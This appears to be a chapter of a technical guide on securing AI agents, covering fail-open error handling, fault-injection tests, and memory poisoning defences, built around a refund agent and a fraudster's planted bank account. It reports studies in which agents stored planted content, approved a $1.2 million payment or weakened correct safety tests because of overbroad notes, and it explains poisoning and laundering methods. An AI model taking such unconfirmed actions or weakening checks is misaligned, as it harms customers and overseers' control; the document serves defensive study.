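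A reversible write can reasonably go ahead if the program records it, someone checks it later, and nothing relies on it in the meantime. For example, the agent could save a note while the check on notes is down, but keep the note out of the prompt until the check has run. Store credit is a harder case because it is reversible only until the customer spends it.

For refunds, the shop can compare the costs. Let $p$ be the share of unscored refunds that are fraudulent, $L$ the loss from each of those, and $c$ the cost of delaying a genuine refund. Failing open is cheaper when

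$$pL < (1-p)\,c$$

With $p$ at 1% and $L$ at $40, approving refunds without a fraud score makes sense if a delay costs more than about 40 cents. One extra email to customer support could cost that much, so the developer's argument holds for average figures. But an attacker who can choose when the check fails raises $p$. If half of the unscored refunds are fraudulent, a delay would have to cost more than $40. The shop can't easily measure $p$ during an outage because its fraud detection service is down.

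A reasonable compromise would be to pay up to, say, $500 a day in small unscored refunds and hold the rest, which would limit an attacker to $500 a day through this route. Whoever handles fraud at the shop should choose the limit and add it to the contract, so that the choice isn't left to a developer writing an error handler.

A limit of this kind doesn't help with a $5,000 refund or the deletion of a database, where a single mistake already does too much damage. Those actions should fail closed. If the delay is dangerous, as it might be with an order for medicine, the organization also needs a person who can act by another route.

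### Searching for fallbacks with AIRA

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents 15 checks for code that conceals its own failures and a scanner that automates 13 of them. The checks cover broad error handlers that swallow exceptions (as in `risk`), scattered fallbacks that together weaken a program's guarantees, and flags or overrides that disable a safeguard. Such a flag deserves attention even if it is off by default, because one configuration change can disable the safeguard.

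Parris ran the scanner on 955 files attributed to AI coding tools and 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. It found 0.435 high-severity findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. Swallowed exceptions were more common in the AI group (263 versus 185), but scattered fallbacks were not (33 versus 35). The comparison gives no separate count for override flags.

Parris suggests that models learn to write such code because human raters penalize a crash more than a quietly degraded result. The comparison covers only finished code, so it can't test that explanation. It also didn't match files by purpose, and a web server may need more error handlers than a mathematics library.

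The findings also may not be defects. Parris notes that some of these patterns are intentional and that the scanner is weaker at reasoning across files. A search for broad error handlers might flag both the original `risk` and the repaired `gate`, because both catch every error. The reviewer still has to check what the caller does with the result. In Gemini CLI, that means tracing the enforcer's ALLOW to the two guards it disables.

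Using a language model for the search may not help much. Parris had one apply the same checks to three individual files, and in two of them it marked as passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed. Nobody established which findings were real, so the scanner may have been wrong in some of these cases.

### Fault-injection tests

A fault-injection test breaks something on purpose and checks what the program does. For the refund agent, a developer can replace the risk service with a fake one that fails in different ways:

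```
for fault in [raise_error, never_answer, "", "high", NaN, 7]:
    reset_test_shop()
    risk_service.replace_with(fault)
    issue_refund("ana", 512, "40.00")
    assert payments.count == 0 and held_refunds.count == 1

reset_test_shop()
risk_service.replace_with(0.1)                  # a healthy service
issue_refund("ana", 512, "40.00")
assert payments.count == 1
```

The original agent would fail this test on the first fault, because it would pay the $40. The test counts payments instead of checking the gate's verdict, since other code might ignore that verdict. The last four lines catch a gate that refuses everything, which would pass the loop. A further test should restore the service, run the job for held refunds twice, and check that the shop pays only once. The other rows of the failure table, such as the one where no approver answers, need their own tests.

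Reviewers can also use fault injection to compare ways of combining several checks. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, planted violations in file changes like those a coding agent might propose. The violations included paths that led outside the permitted folder, disguised credentials and silenced tests. Each way of combining the checks judged the same 174 cases, 87 with a violation and 87 matched controls.

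One rule required every applicable gate to pass, so a gate that returned no result would also block the change. Another added up weighted warnings and blocked the change if the sum reached a threshold. The last checked only the declared file path and the form of the change.

| Rule | Violations admitted (of 87) | Controls refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| Every gate must pass | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, published example settings | 80 | 0 |
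| Weighted sum, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 2 |
| Declared path and form only | 62 | 0 |

The example settings did badly because they gave the three warnings weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 but set the threshold at 0.6. No single warning could stop a change. Zabolotnii proves that, if each warning is either on or off and each occurs alone in some case, the weighted sum matches the every-gate rule exactly when

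$$0 < \tau \le \min_i w_i$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $w_i$ are the weights. In other words, any one warning must be enough to refuse. A weighted sum also invites the mistake in `risk`, because a detector that has crashed is likely to add 0 to the total unless the developer handles that case separately.

The zeros in the table overstate how well the gates work. The every-gate rule admitted seven violations in the first run, and Zabolotnii then improved the gates and retested them on the same cases. On 124 new cases, written by another company's model without access to the gates' code, the rule admitted 35 of 79 violations. Zabolotnii judged that the detectors should have caught 16 of those 35. The tuned weighted sum admitted exactly the same cases, so a better rule for combining warnings can't make up for a missing warning.

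Another 18 hand-written sequences included unavailable reviewers and out-of-date approvals. The full system gave the expected result in all 18, compared with 16 for a version that assumed a reviewer was always available. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected results, so the test mainly shows that the system follows its own specification.

The 174 cases replaced an earlier set of 280, most of which turned out to be near-copies. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the gate's code is private. It also planted bad changes without breaking the detectors, so it provides little evidence about timeouts or unreadable replies. The study didn't measure how refusals affect real use, including delays and queues for reviewers. A team would need that information to decide when failing open is worth the risk.

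## How false or hostile content enters stored memory

None of the repairs so far changes `save_note`, which saves text that goes into the prompt of the customer's next conversation. Instructions hidden in a ticket can normally influence the model only while it is reading that ticket. If they reach a saved note, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and the harm may come weeks later in a conversation where nobody sends anything hostile.

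### What an agent stores and what uses it

Agents keep several kinds of state between steps or sessions. For each kind, the reviewer should check whether code acts on the stored value or only the model reads it.

| Stored state | Example | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | `messages`, if the shop saves it so a customer can continue later | mostly the model, but code may run a tool call it finds there |
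| Summary | a short version of a long conversation | the model |
| Retrieved notes | `notes[customer]` | the model |
| Preference file | "reply in Spanish" or "skip confirmation" | the model if the file goes into the prompt, code if the program reads it as settings |
| Cached approval | a record that a staff member approved a refund | code |
| Task checkpoint | `failed_refunds` and `held_refunds` | code |

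When code acts on a stored value, a false value takes effect every time. If `issue_refund` accepted cached approvals, anyone who could write an approval record could approve a refund, so the reviewer has to find every function that writes these records. A false note is less certain to do harm, because the agent must retrieve it and the model must rely on it. The reviewer needs tests to estimate how often that happens.

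The worst defects let the model write state that code acts on. Suppose a developer gives the model a tool for updating the preference file, and `ask_person` reads a `skip_approval` setting from the same file. A sentence in a ticket could then get the model to turn off staff approval. The shop should keep permissions in a separate store that none of the model's tools can write to.

### Loading saved state

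Loading a checkpoint can also let an attacker run code, through a flaw unrelated to language models. To save a task, a program turns its objects into bytes, and to resume, it turns the bytes back into objects, which is called deserialization. In some formats, such as Python's pickle, a file can make the program call functions while loading it. Anyone who can replace that file can run code with the agent's privileges. Checking the loaded values doesn't prevent this, because the code runs during loading.

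```
state = unpickle(read(file))                          # unsafe

data = read(file)
if not valid_signature(data, KEY):  return "refused"
state = check_schema(parse_json(data))
```

The second version uses JSON, which holds only data, and rejects unexpected fields. The program computes the signature with a secret key when it saves the checkpoint, so a valid signature shows that nobody without the key has changed the file. The agent's file tools must not be able to read that key.

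A checkpoint with a valid signature can still contain false or outdated information. If the checkpoint contains a fraudulent ticket, the program signs it with everything else. An old checkpoint also keeps its valid signature, so restoring one from before a refund could make the agent pay the refund again if refunds lack a fixed identifier.

### Who can cause a write

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write to its long-term memory:

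- Something the agent reads tells it to remember a statement, and it does.
- The system prompt tells the model to save useful information, and the model decides what counts.
- The conversation reaches a length limit or ends, and the program has the model summarize it for storage.
- The model turns a completed task into a procedure for later use.

A reviewer who searches only for calls to `save_note` could miss the summaries, because the program starts them itself. An outsider can also influence when the program summarizes, since a long web page or email brings the conversation closer to its limit.

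Saved procedures need particular care because the agent follows them step by step. HERMES, an agent that revises its own procedures, treats a step as validated if it ran without an error, so a harmful step that causes no errors becomes more established with each use.

Dash and colleagues consider attackers who can't write as the user and can only plant content in things the agent reads. These attacks still succeeded about half the time on average against HERMES and OpenClaw.

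`save_note` has two defects of its own. The model chooses the customer, so one customer's ticket could lead to a note in another customer's file. The tool also stores no provenance, which is a record of where an item came from and what it was derived from. A repaired version needs both:

```
tool save_note(customer, text, sources):     # dispatch sets customer and sources
    notes.add(owner = customer, text = text, sources = sources,
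              trust = lowest_trust(sources), saved_at = now())
```

As with refunds, `dispatch` sets the customer. It also lists everything the model has read in the conversation as a source, and the model can't change that list. The trust label is crude. Nearly every conversation includes a ticket, so nearly every note will have low trust, which is inconvenient but accurate. The shop could raise a note's trust after an event outside the conversation, such as when the customer confirms a detail in their account settings.

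### How the agent chooses what to read

The refund agent loads all of a customer's notes. Agents with more memory usually search it by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the program ranks the stored items by how closely their vectors match the vector of the current request. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

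Here $q$ is the vector of the request and $m$ is the vector of a stored item. The score depends only on the two texts, not on who wrote the item, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. A false note about refund accounts will probably rank above a true note about deliveries when a user asks about refunds. An attacker who can guess what users will ask can word a message to match their questions.

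The search should exclude other customers' notes before ranking results. It should also return each note's provenance in separate fields that code can read. If the program passes only the text to the model, the model has to infer where the note came from.

### How an outside claim becomes an established fact

The repaired `issue_refund` always pays the card on the order, so no note can redirect the money. Suppose the shop now lets the agent send the refund to a bank account that the model supplies if the card has expired.

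A fraudster emails Ana, a customer, and claims that her refunds now go to account 4471. Ana pastes the email into a ticket and asks whether it is genuine. With the original `save_note`, the following could happen:

1. `read_ticket` returns Ana's question and the email. The model can still see that the claim came from a stranger and that Ana doubts it.
2. The model answers her and saves the note "Refund account: 4471". The note leaves out the stranger and the doubt.
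3. `save_note` stores those words in Ana's file, without their origin.
4. A month later, Ana reports a broken kettle, and her card has expired. `handle` places the note next to the shop's own policy, where it looks like something the shop knows about her.
5. The model requests a refund to account 4471. The customer, the order and the amount are all correct.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, named this failure. They rank sources by authority, with content from outside near the bottom, the user's own history higher up, and anything the user has explicitly confirmed higher still. A summary should never move a claim up this ranking:

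$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \preceq \min_{o \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(q)} \mathrm{auth}(o)$$

Here $q$ is a claim in memory, $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it, and $\mathrm{auth}$ is the level of authority. A claim may have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform has recorded an event such as the user confirming the claim. Ana's note breaks this rule because a stranger's claim becomes part of her history.

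The note also causes the refund without being evidence for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, and points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A log showing that the agent read the note before it paid would explain the payment but not justify it.

Xu and colleagues measured laundering on cases adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories, 99% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history or something similarly trusted, but only 8% led to the harmful action. Counting only harmful actions would have missed most of the false memories, which could still do damage in a later task.

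Filtering the memories for signs of their origin didn't reduce the attacks at all, because the model had already removed those signs when it summarized the memories. Having the model write the origin into the memory's text didn't protect the agent either. On 30 invented cases with the same model, 97% of attacks succeeded with such text and 87% without it. The difference is three cases, so the text probably didn't make things worse. The origin became useful when the platform recorded it in fields that the model could not write and code checked those fields before the agent acted.

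The models that wrote these memories were mostly small and fairly old, and the prompt that produced the laundering did not ask them to track sources, so newer agents may launder less often. But the original `save_note` has nowhere to store an origin, so Ana's doubt would be lost unless the model happened to write it into the note, however capable the model was.

### What the attacker needs

AgentPoison (2024) showed that a planted record could control an agent's actions, and MINJA (2025) used prompts to get agents to save malicious records. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues that both attacks are impractical because the attacker has to reach the memory store or talk to the agent directly, which would require the user's credentials.

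This objection is fair for a personal assistant but much weaker for a service with many users. Anyone who buys a kettle may write to the refund agent, so an attacker like MINJA's could be an ordinary customer. Whether that customer can harm others depends on how well the program separates each customer's notes, and the original `save_note` did not separate them.

In Torres and colleagues' study, the attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations to someone whose agent reads them automatically. They tested five published memory designs with four models. Each agent first processed a simulated working week of emails and meetings, then received a planted message in one of 16 scenarios. Later, the user made an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to email a colleague.

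The agents saved about 98% of the planted content, but such agents tend to save nearly everything they receive. The activation rate, which measures how often the planted memory changed the agent's behavior, is more informative. It averaged about 60% and was lowest, at 28%, for a design that treats memories as examples of past tasks instead of facts.

The attackers worded their messages to resemble likely requests, using a different embedding model from the one the agents used. With two of the four language models, agents still retrieved the planted memory in 79% to 100% of tests. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which embedding model the search uses.

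More access to the agent may not help an attacker. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) sent false content to agents through user messages, tool results and messages from other agents. User messages corrupted the agents' later answers less often than the other two routes. A reviewer who excludes attackers with the user's password still has to deal with tool results and messages from other agents.

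Both studies suggest that rewriting content before storing it makes an attack somewhat less likely to survive. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, agents that stored text intact were the most vulnerable, and agents that broke it into separate facts were the least vulnerable. But rewriting can also remove information about where the content came from, as it did for Ana, so developers who rely on it should record the source first.

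### Notes that do harm without an attacker

A note can also be dangerous when everyone involved is honest. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The note was then loaded into a new session with a high-stakes task, where the safe choice was to ask the user or run an optional check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time without notes. With notes, Sonnet took it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

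In one example, a user let Sonnet 4.6 delete some benchmark results without checking again. The model recorded in a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. The next task was a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model approved the payment configuration in all ten trials with the note and in none without it.

The failure can happen when the agent writes the note or when it reads it. Write $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ for the situations that the original conversation $H$ covers, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ for those the note $m$ covers. The agent has made the note too broad if

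$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

that is, if the note covers some situation that the conversation did not. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

Narrower notes helped surprisingly little. Notes that the audit rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Even the complete original transcript raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for the two models, so an agent can read an accurate record and still apply it too widely.

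Coding agents also misapplied correct procedures. After ten sessions in which updating an outdated test was the right fix, Claude Sonnet 5's notes led it to weaken correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard. It did so in 82% of runs with the notes and 3% without them.

Not all of the newest models did better. On the tasks that required confirmation, notes led to unsafe actions about 39% of the time for Sonnet 5, 16% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure and loaded each note automatically, so these rates don't show how often the failure happens in normal use.

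A customer might tell the refund agent "don't ask, just refund it" about a single order. If the model saves this as "customer dislikes questions", it may later guess which of two broken items the customer means instead of asking. The saved note can't let the model skip staff approval on a large refund, because `gate` never reads the notes.

### What screening at write time can do

A write-time screen checks a proposed memory before the agent stores it. Gao and colleagues tested several of these screens, and defenses at other stages, on 1,227 cases with ten models. The attacks came in three forms. In the simplest, a single record was openly false or harmful. In the second, the attacker split the false information among several records that each looked harmless. In the third, the record had no effect until a certain task came up, such as preparing a monthly report.

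The figures below are the percentages of answers that matched what the attacker wanted:

| Defense | All attacks | Single record | Split records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Favor reliable sources when retrieving | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Check consistency before storing | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Ask a language model before storing | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
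| Several defenses combined | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time defenses have a structural blind spot for split and dormant records. The table partly supports this conclusion. The consistency check prevented 89% of the successful single-record attacks, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones.

The evidence for a blind spot is weaker for dormant records, because the language model prevented about three quarters of those attacks, roughly the same share as for single records. One dormant record in the study told the agent to copy a monthly report to an outside address, which a careful reader could recognize as dangerous before the end of the month.

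Split records are a harder problem. To see how two records combine, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the agent's answer when it no longer sees record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when it sees neither $i$ nor $j$. Their interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

If the false answer depends on both records, hiding either one restores the normal answer. All three changes then equal 1, and so does $\Omega_{ij}$. If the records act independently, $\Omega_{ij}$ is 0. After an incident, staff who delete one note may see the problem disappear while the other fragments remain in memory. A screen that checks one proposed note at a time can also miss fragments that produce a false answer only in combination.

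Prompt-injection detectors are a poor substitute for a memory screen. Torres and colleagues found that a ChatGPT-based detector caught 85% of planted messages containing orders, but only 6% of those containing false facts or polite requests. A specialized filter caught no messages of either kind. Such a detector would have nothing to flag in Ana's note because it contains no instruction.

They also built three screens of their own. The middle one has a language model score each proposed memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness to future tasks ($u$), reliability ($r$), how clearly it comes from a known source ($o$), and type ($t$). Instructions get 1 for type, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. The screen stores the memory if

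$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

For Ana's note, the model might reasonably give a refund account the top score for usefulness and zero for reliability. The first sum is then 0.6, so the note passes. If the account counts as a contact detail from an untrusted email, with $o$ at 0.2, the second value is 0.08 and the note passes again. No fact or contact detail can fail the second test, because its type score is too low. In experiments, this screen let through at least 70% of the planted memories.

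In the strictest screen, one model judges directly whether a memory could do harm and checks it against other memories, while a second model looks for signs that the first was manipulated. The screen reduced the share of planted memories stored to 15% on average for three of the four models tested, but only to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. The agents remained almost as useful, even on tasks with genuine changes such as a later deadline. However, the attackers did not know about the screen, and someone who did could word a message to satisfy its checklist.

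A write-time screen is therefore worth having, but the shop should use ordinary code for as much of the job as possible. Code can reliably set a note's owner and origin, limit its length, and refuse the note if the screen fails. The shop could also replace free text with a few fixed choices, such as the customer's preferred language, so that a note couldn't contain an account number.

A language model has to judge free text, and it often lacks the information to do so. If Ana really changes her bank, the true note will look just like the fraudulent one. A consistency check would flag both notes if her file already contained an account, and neither if it didn't. The screen also can't account for every later use of an honest note about skipping questions. When the agent is about to pay, the program has the account, the amount and the order, and can ask Ana to confirm all three.

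## Checking memory before a high-risk action

Ana's false note does no harm until the model generates a request for a refund to account 4471, so the program has a second chance to catch it. Validation at the moment of action means that, just before a high-risk action runs, code checks every stored value the action depends on.

### Five questions about a stored record

The check has to answer five separate questions, because a record can pass any four and fail the fifth. Suppose the agent stores customers' confirmations, such as "Ana agreed to receive $40 for order 512 in account 7203". Each record below fails only the question beside it:

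| Question | Record that fails it | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record intact? | Ana confirmed account 7203, but someone with database access later changed the number to 4471. | a signature from when the program saved the record |
| Who originated it? | The record has the right customer, order and amount, but its text came from a stranger's email. | an origin field that the model can't write |
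| Does it belong to this user? | Ben confirmed this exact refund from his own login, but the order is Ana's. | the owner of the record and of the order |
| Is it still current? | Ana confirmed the refund, then closed the account. | an expiry date, or a fresh lookup |
| Does it authorize this action? | Ana gave the shop her account number to trace a missing payment, and never agreed to receive refunds there. | the tool, order, account and amount |

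Checking a signature answers only the first question, so signing Ana's note would just protect the false account number from changes. Even this first check may be uncommon. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent traces and provenance and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

The five questions don't cover whether the record is true. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) points out that an origin label describes the channel a memory arrived on, so the memory may be accurate or wrong whether or not that channel is trusted. For example, Ana could mistype her own account number, and the program would have to consult something other than the record to find out.

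How long a record stays current depends partly on what it describes. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives each fact a period in which it holds and a class for how fast such facts change, from permanent to ephemeral. A shop could store the same two fields with each record, so that a delivery address for one order expires within weeks and a preferred language lasts for years.

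Memory products can't yet do this reliably by themselves. Spencer cites a test of how well they handle updated facts, in which two well-known products, Mem0 and Zep, scored 18 and 7 out of 100. Dates don't help much if the model still sees the old values. In Spencer's own experiment, an agent with separate dated versions of each fact answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, compared with 79 when the history was in ordinary prose. The agent did worse with the dated store because it also returned outdated versions. Code should therefore remove expired values before the model reads them.

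### The non-amplification rule

The second and fifth questions need a common scale, so that code can compare where a value came from with what the agent wants to do with it. Xu and colleagues provide one in their non-amplification rule. Its first part is the limit on summaries from before: a claim in memory has no more authority than its least trusted source. The second part applies when the agent acts:

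$$\text{run } a \text{ only if } \min_{m \,\in\, S(a)} \mathrm{auth}(m) \succeq \mathrm{required}(\rho)$$

Here $a$ is the tool call, $S(a)$ is the set of memories that support its arguments, and $\rho$ is the call's risk class. The least trusted of those memories must have at least the trust level that the risk class requires.

Xu and colleagues use six levels of authority, which the table numbers from 0 to 5:

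| Level | Source | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | nothing |
| 1 | outside content, such as an email or web page | reading and searching |
| 2 | output of a trusted tool | reading and searching |
| 3 | the user's own history | also opening a saved workflow or account page |
| 4 | something the user explicitly confirmed | also payments, deletions, outgoing email and password changes |
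| 5 | the system itself | everything above |

For example, the claim "Ana's refund account is 4471" has only one source, the stranger's email, which is at level 1. Ana also mentions the account in her ticket, but only to ask whether the email is genuine. The claim therefore has level 1, and the gate blocks the refund because it requires level 4.

The gate would block the refund even if the agent had wrongly filed the note as Ana's own history, because that would raise the claim only to level 3. If Ana confirms account 4471 for this refund, the program records the event, the claim reaches level 4, and the refund can run. Her earlier confirmation of account 7203 has no effect, because it concerns a different account.

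To apply the rule, the gate must identify which memories an argument came from. It first uses any memory identifiers in the tool call. If there are none, it converts the account, file or address to a standard form and searches for memories with the same value. If the match is missing or unclear, it treats every memory the agent retrieved as a source, so one untrusted memory is enough to block a payment.

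If the check took the minimum over every memory that mentions an account, a stranger could block Ana's refunds by putting her real account number in an email. The minimum should cover only the support that the claim needs. In the firewall's policy, a recorded confirmation of the same account is enough, whatever else mentions it.

Level 2 makes sense for `read_ticket`, a trusted tool that returns text written by strangers. But the shop's order database is also a trusted tool, and at level 2 its records couldn't authorize a refund to the card used for the purchase. The shop would have to treat its payment records as system data, which is reasonable only if none of the agent's tools can write to them.

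### Fetch again, confirm or refuse

A blocked refund still has to go somewhere. The program can fetch the account from the system of record (the database that the shop treats as the authority on that value), ask the customer to confirm the exact payment, or refuse. The function below uses all three. `suggested` is the account in the model's tool call, which may come from a note:

```
function refund_destination(customer, order, cents, suggested):
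    try:
        if cards.is_active(order.card):  return order.card
        saved = settings.refund_account(customer)                # fetch again
        if saved is not none:            return saved
        if suggested is none:            return REFUSE           # refuse
        shown = fixed_copy(customer, order.id, suggested, cents)
        if ask_customer(shown) == YES:   return shown.account    # confirm
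    on error:  return HOLD
    return REFUSE
```

`issue_refund` pays only the card or account that this function returns. It stops on `REFUSE` and adds the refund to `held_refunds` on `HOLD`.

Fetching the value again is the best repair when possible. If Ana's account settings contain 7203, the money goes there and the false note has no effect, even if nobody notices it is false. But the reviewer must check who can write to the settings. If a tool lets the model update them, the agent could copy 4471 from the note into the settings, and `refund_destination` would then return it as an official value. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this a trusted-tool echo.

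Customer confirmation works for values that no database holds. `ask_customer` should show the account, the amount and the order on a page where the customer is logged in, and code should read the answer. If the customer replied in the chat, the model would have to interpret the reply and might take "yes, the kettle is broken" as consent. The page should also show where the account came from, such as "an email you pasted on March 3".

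A customer who believes the fraudster will still confirm the wrong account. Xu and colleagues exclude this case from what their system protects against. For bank accounts, the shop might do better to drop the confirmation branch, refuse the action, and ask the customer to add an account in the settings. That takes the customer a minute longer, but the shop never asks her to confirm a fraudster's account number.

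The line `on error: return HOLD` matters as much as the lookups because it stops the program from paying the remembered account when the settings service is down. A developer might instead use that account as a backup, but the program would then pay account 4471 during an outage and 7203 the rest of the time, so the fraudster would only have to wait for an outage or cause one. A remembered value is a fine backup for low-risk settings, such as the customer's preferred language.

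### Why a cached approval needs a scope and an expiry

The shop could save Ana's confirmation and reuse it to avoid asking her the same thing twice. Suppose she approves a $40 refund to account 7203 in March and the agent stores "account 7203: approved". In October, the agent would also accept that record as approval for a $900 refund, even if she had closed the account in the summer.

The approval therefore needs a limited scope and an expiry. Louck uses the narrowest version, a single-use token that contains the tool, the account, the amount, a timestamp and a number that the program never reuses.

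Xu and colleagues would allow wider scopes, such as any refund below a certain amount until a certain date, as long as the user, the target and the risk class stay the same. They tested only yes-or-no confirmations, so their results don't show how long an approval should last. Refunds are rare for any one customer, so requiring a new approval for each one adds little work. A wider scope is easier to justify for an agent that pays the same supplier every week, with a limit on each payment and on the monthly total.

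### How the firewall performed

Xu and colleagues built their rule into software they call the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. In their largest test, they took 3,680 web pages from a benchmark of attacks on browser agents and stored each one as a memory. They paired the 1,824 malicious pages with a high-risk action the user had not confirmed, and the 1,856 harmless pages with an action the user had confirmed.

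| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Look for suspicious words in the page | 68.9% | 98.5% |
| Look for typical injection phrases | 60.9% | 98.5% |
| Block risky text that lacks a confirmation phrase | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Infer the source from the memory's text, leniently | 60.9% | 98.5% |
| Infer the source from the memory's text, strictly | 0% | 0% |
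| Gate without reliable origin records | 0% | 0% |
| Full firewall | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows only that the firewall follows its rule, because every legitimate action in the test had a recorded confirmation, every attack lacked one, and the firewall checks for exactly that record. The other rows are more informative because they show that no method that relied on the text could separate legitimate actions from attacks. The gate without reliable origin records stopped every attack, but it also stopped every legitimate action.

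Another test used 726 recorded agent runs, 629 of them malicious. None of the 629 attacks passed, which puts the true rate below about 0.5% for attacks of this kind. Xu and colleagues then damaged the firewall's records to see what it depends on:

| Damage to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of origin labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
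| 10% of sources relabeled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions relabeled as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records only caused refusals, because the firewall treats a missing label as "unknown". Relabeling sources as user history let no attacks through either, because these actions required a confirmation. Forged confirmations and wrong risk labels did let attacks through, and the share of attacks that succeeded roughly matched the share of confirmations or labels that were corrupted. A reviewer with limited time should start with the code that writes confirmations and the table that assigns each tool its risk class.

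The firewall also refused legitimate actions when the agent's search missed the relevant confirmation. With 20 distracting memories in the store, the agent completed 79.4% of legitimate actions when each search returned ten results and 99.0% when it returned 20. Having code look up the confirmation by customer and order, instead of relying on similarity search, would avoid this loss.

### Louck's origin-bound authority

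Like Xu and colleagues, Louck starts from the problem that an attacker can change how trustworthy a memory looks. Besides the trusted-tool echo, this can happen when the agent summarizes outside content in its own words, or when an attacker plants several copies of a false claim that seem to confirm each other. When the agent saves a memory, Louck's system sets its authority based on its origin. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, including a tool's output if untrusted content went into the call.

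Before a high-risk action, the gate finds the value that matters, such as the account, and then decides in this order:

1. If no untrusted memory led to the value, it allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources support the value, it allows the action.
3. If the user has freshly authorized this exact action, it uses up the authorization and allows the action.
4. Otherwise, it denies the action.

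The second step can make outside information usable without asking the user. When Louck removed it, attacks still failed, but the agents completed 77% of tasks, down from 96%.

Louck compared the system with simplified versions of three other kinds of defense, on eight models from six companies. The "laundering" column averages the three ways of disguising a memory's origin:

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
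|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Track which memory came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Control data flow within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's system | 0% | 0% |

The session-based defense assumes that stored memory is clean, so it was certain to fail here. The result for content scoring is stronger evidence, because Louck also tried to tune that approach. A model rated each memory for maliciousness, and Louck varied the blocking threshold. Stopping every laundering attack required blocking every legitimate action too. At thresholds that allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

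Louck's guarantee depends on correct origin labels. The program assigns them by channel, so it must know which channel each item really came from. Ana, for example, pasted the stranger's email into her ticket while logged in. If the program labeled everything from her login as "user", the email could support high-risk actions, because Louck's system allows user content to do so. The shop therefore has to label ticket text as outside content, whoever submitted it. The firewall's rule is safer in this case because it requires confirmation even for the user's own history.

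The two trusted sources must also be independent. When the gate required two sources, an attacker who controlled only one never succeeded, but an attacker who controlled two independent sources succeeded in 67% of attempts. The rate was the same for two sources with a shared owner or supplier, until the gate counted them as one. For the refund agent, the account settings and a payment provider's copy of them would count as one source, and a bank's own confirmation of the account holder would count as a second.

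A reviewer should look hardest at the first step, because it can fail open. If the program fails to trace the account number to an untrusted memory, it allows the payment. Louck acknowledges that tracing is difficult. Some of the experiments traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value, and a model might assemble an account number from several fragments. The firewall handles an unclear match more safely, by including every retrieved memory in the check.

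Louck also offers a machine-checked proof of limited scope. A program explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. The extension to systems of any size relies partly on an argument by hand. The proof assumes correct labels, so the reviewer still has to check that a particular agent's code assigns them correctly.

### What memory defenses cost

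Both systems leave low-trust memories in the store but restrict what those memories can authorize. A developer might prefer to keep such memories away from the model altogether. Karunanidhi tested this approach with Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, on 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short conversations that stated a false answer, such as 15 playlists instead of 20. Aegis's write-time screen blocked none of these 360 memories. They made up about 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

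Aegis also ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the two weights. Ordinary conversation has a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted content has 0, so an untrusted memory ranks higher if its lead in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

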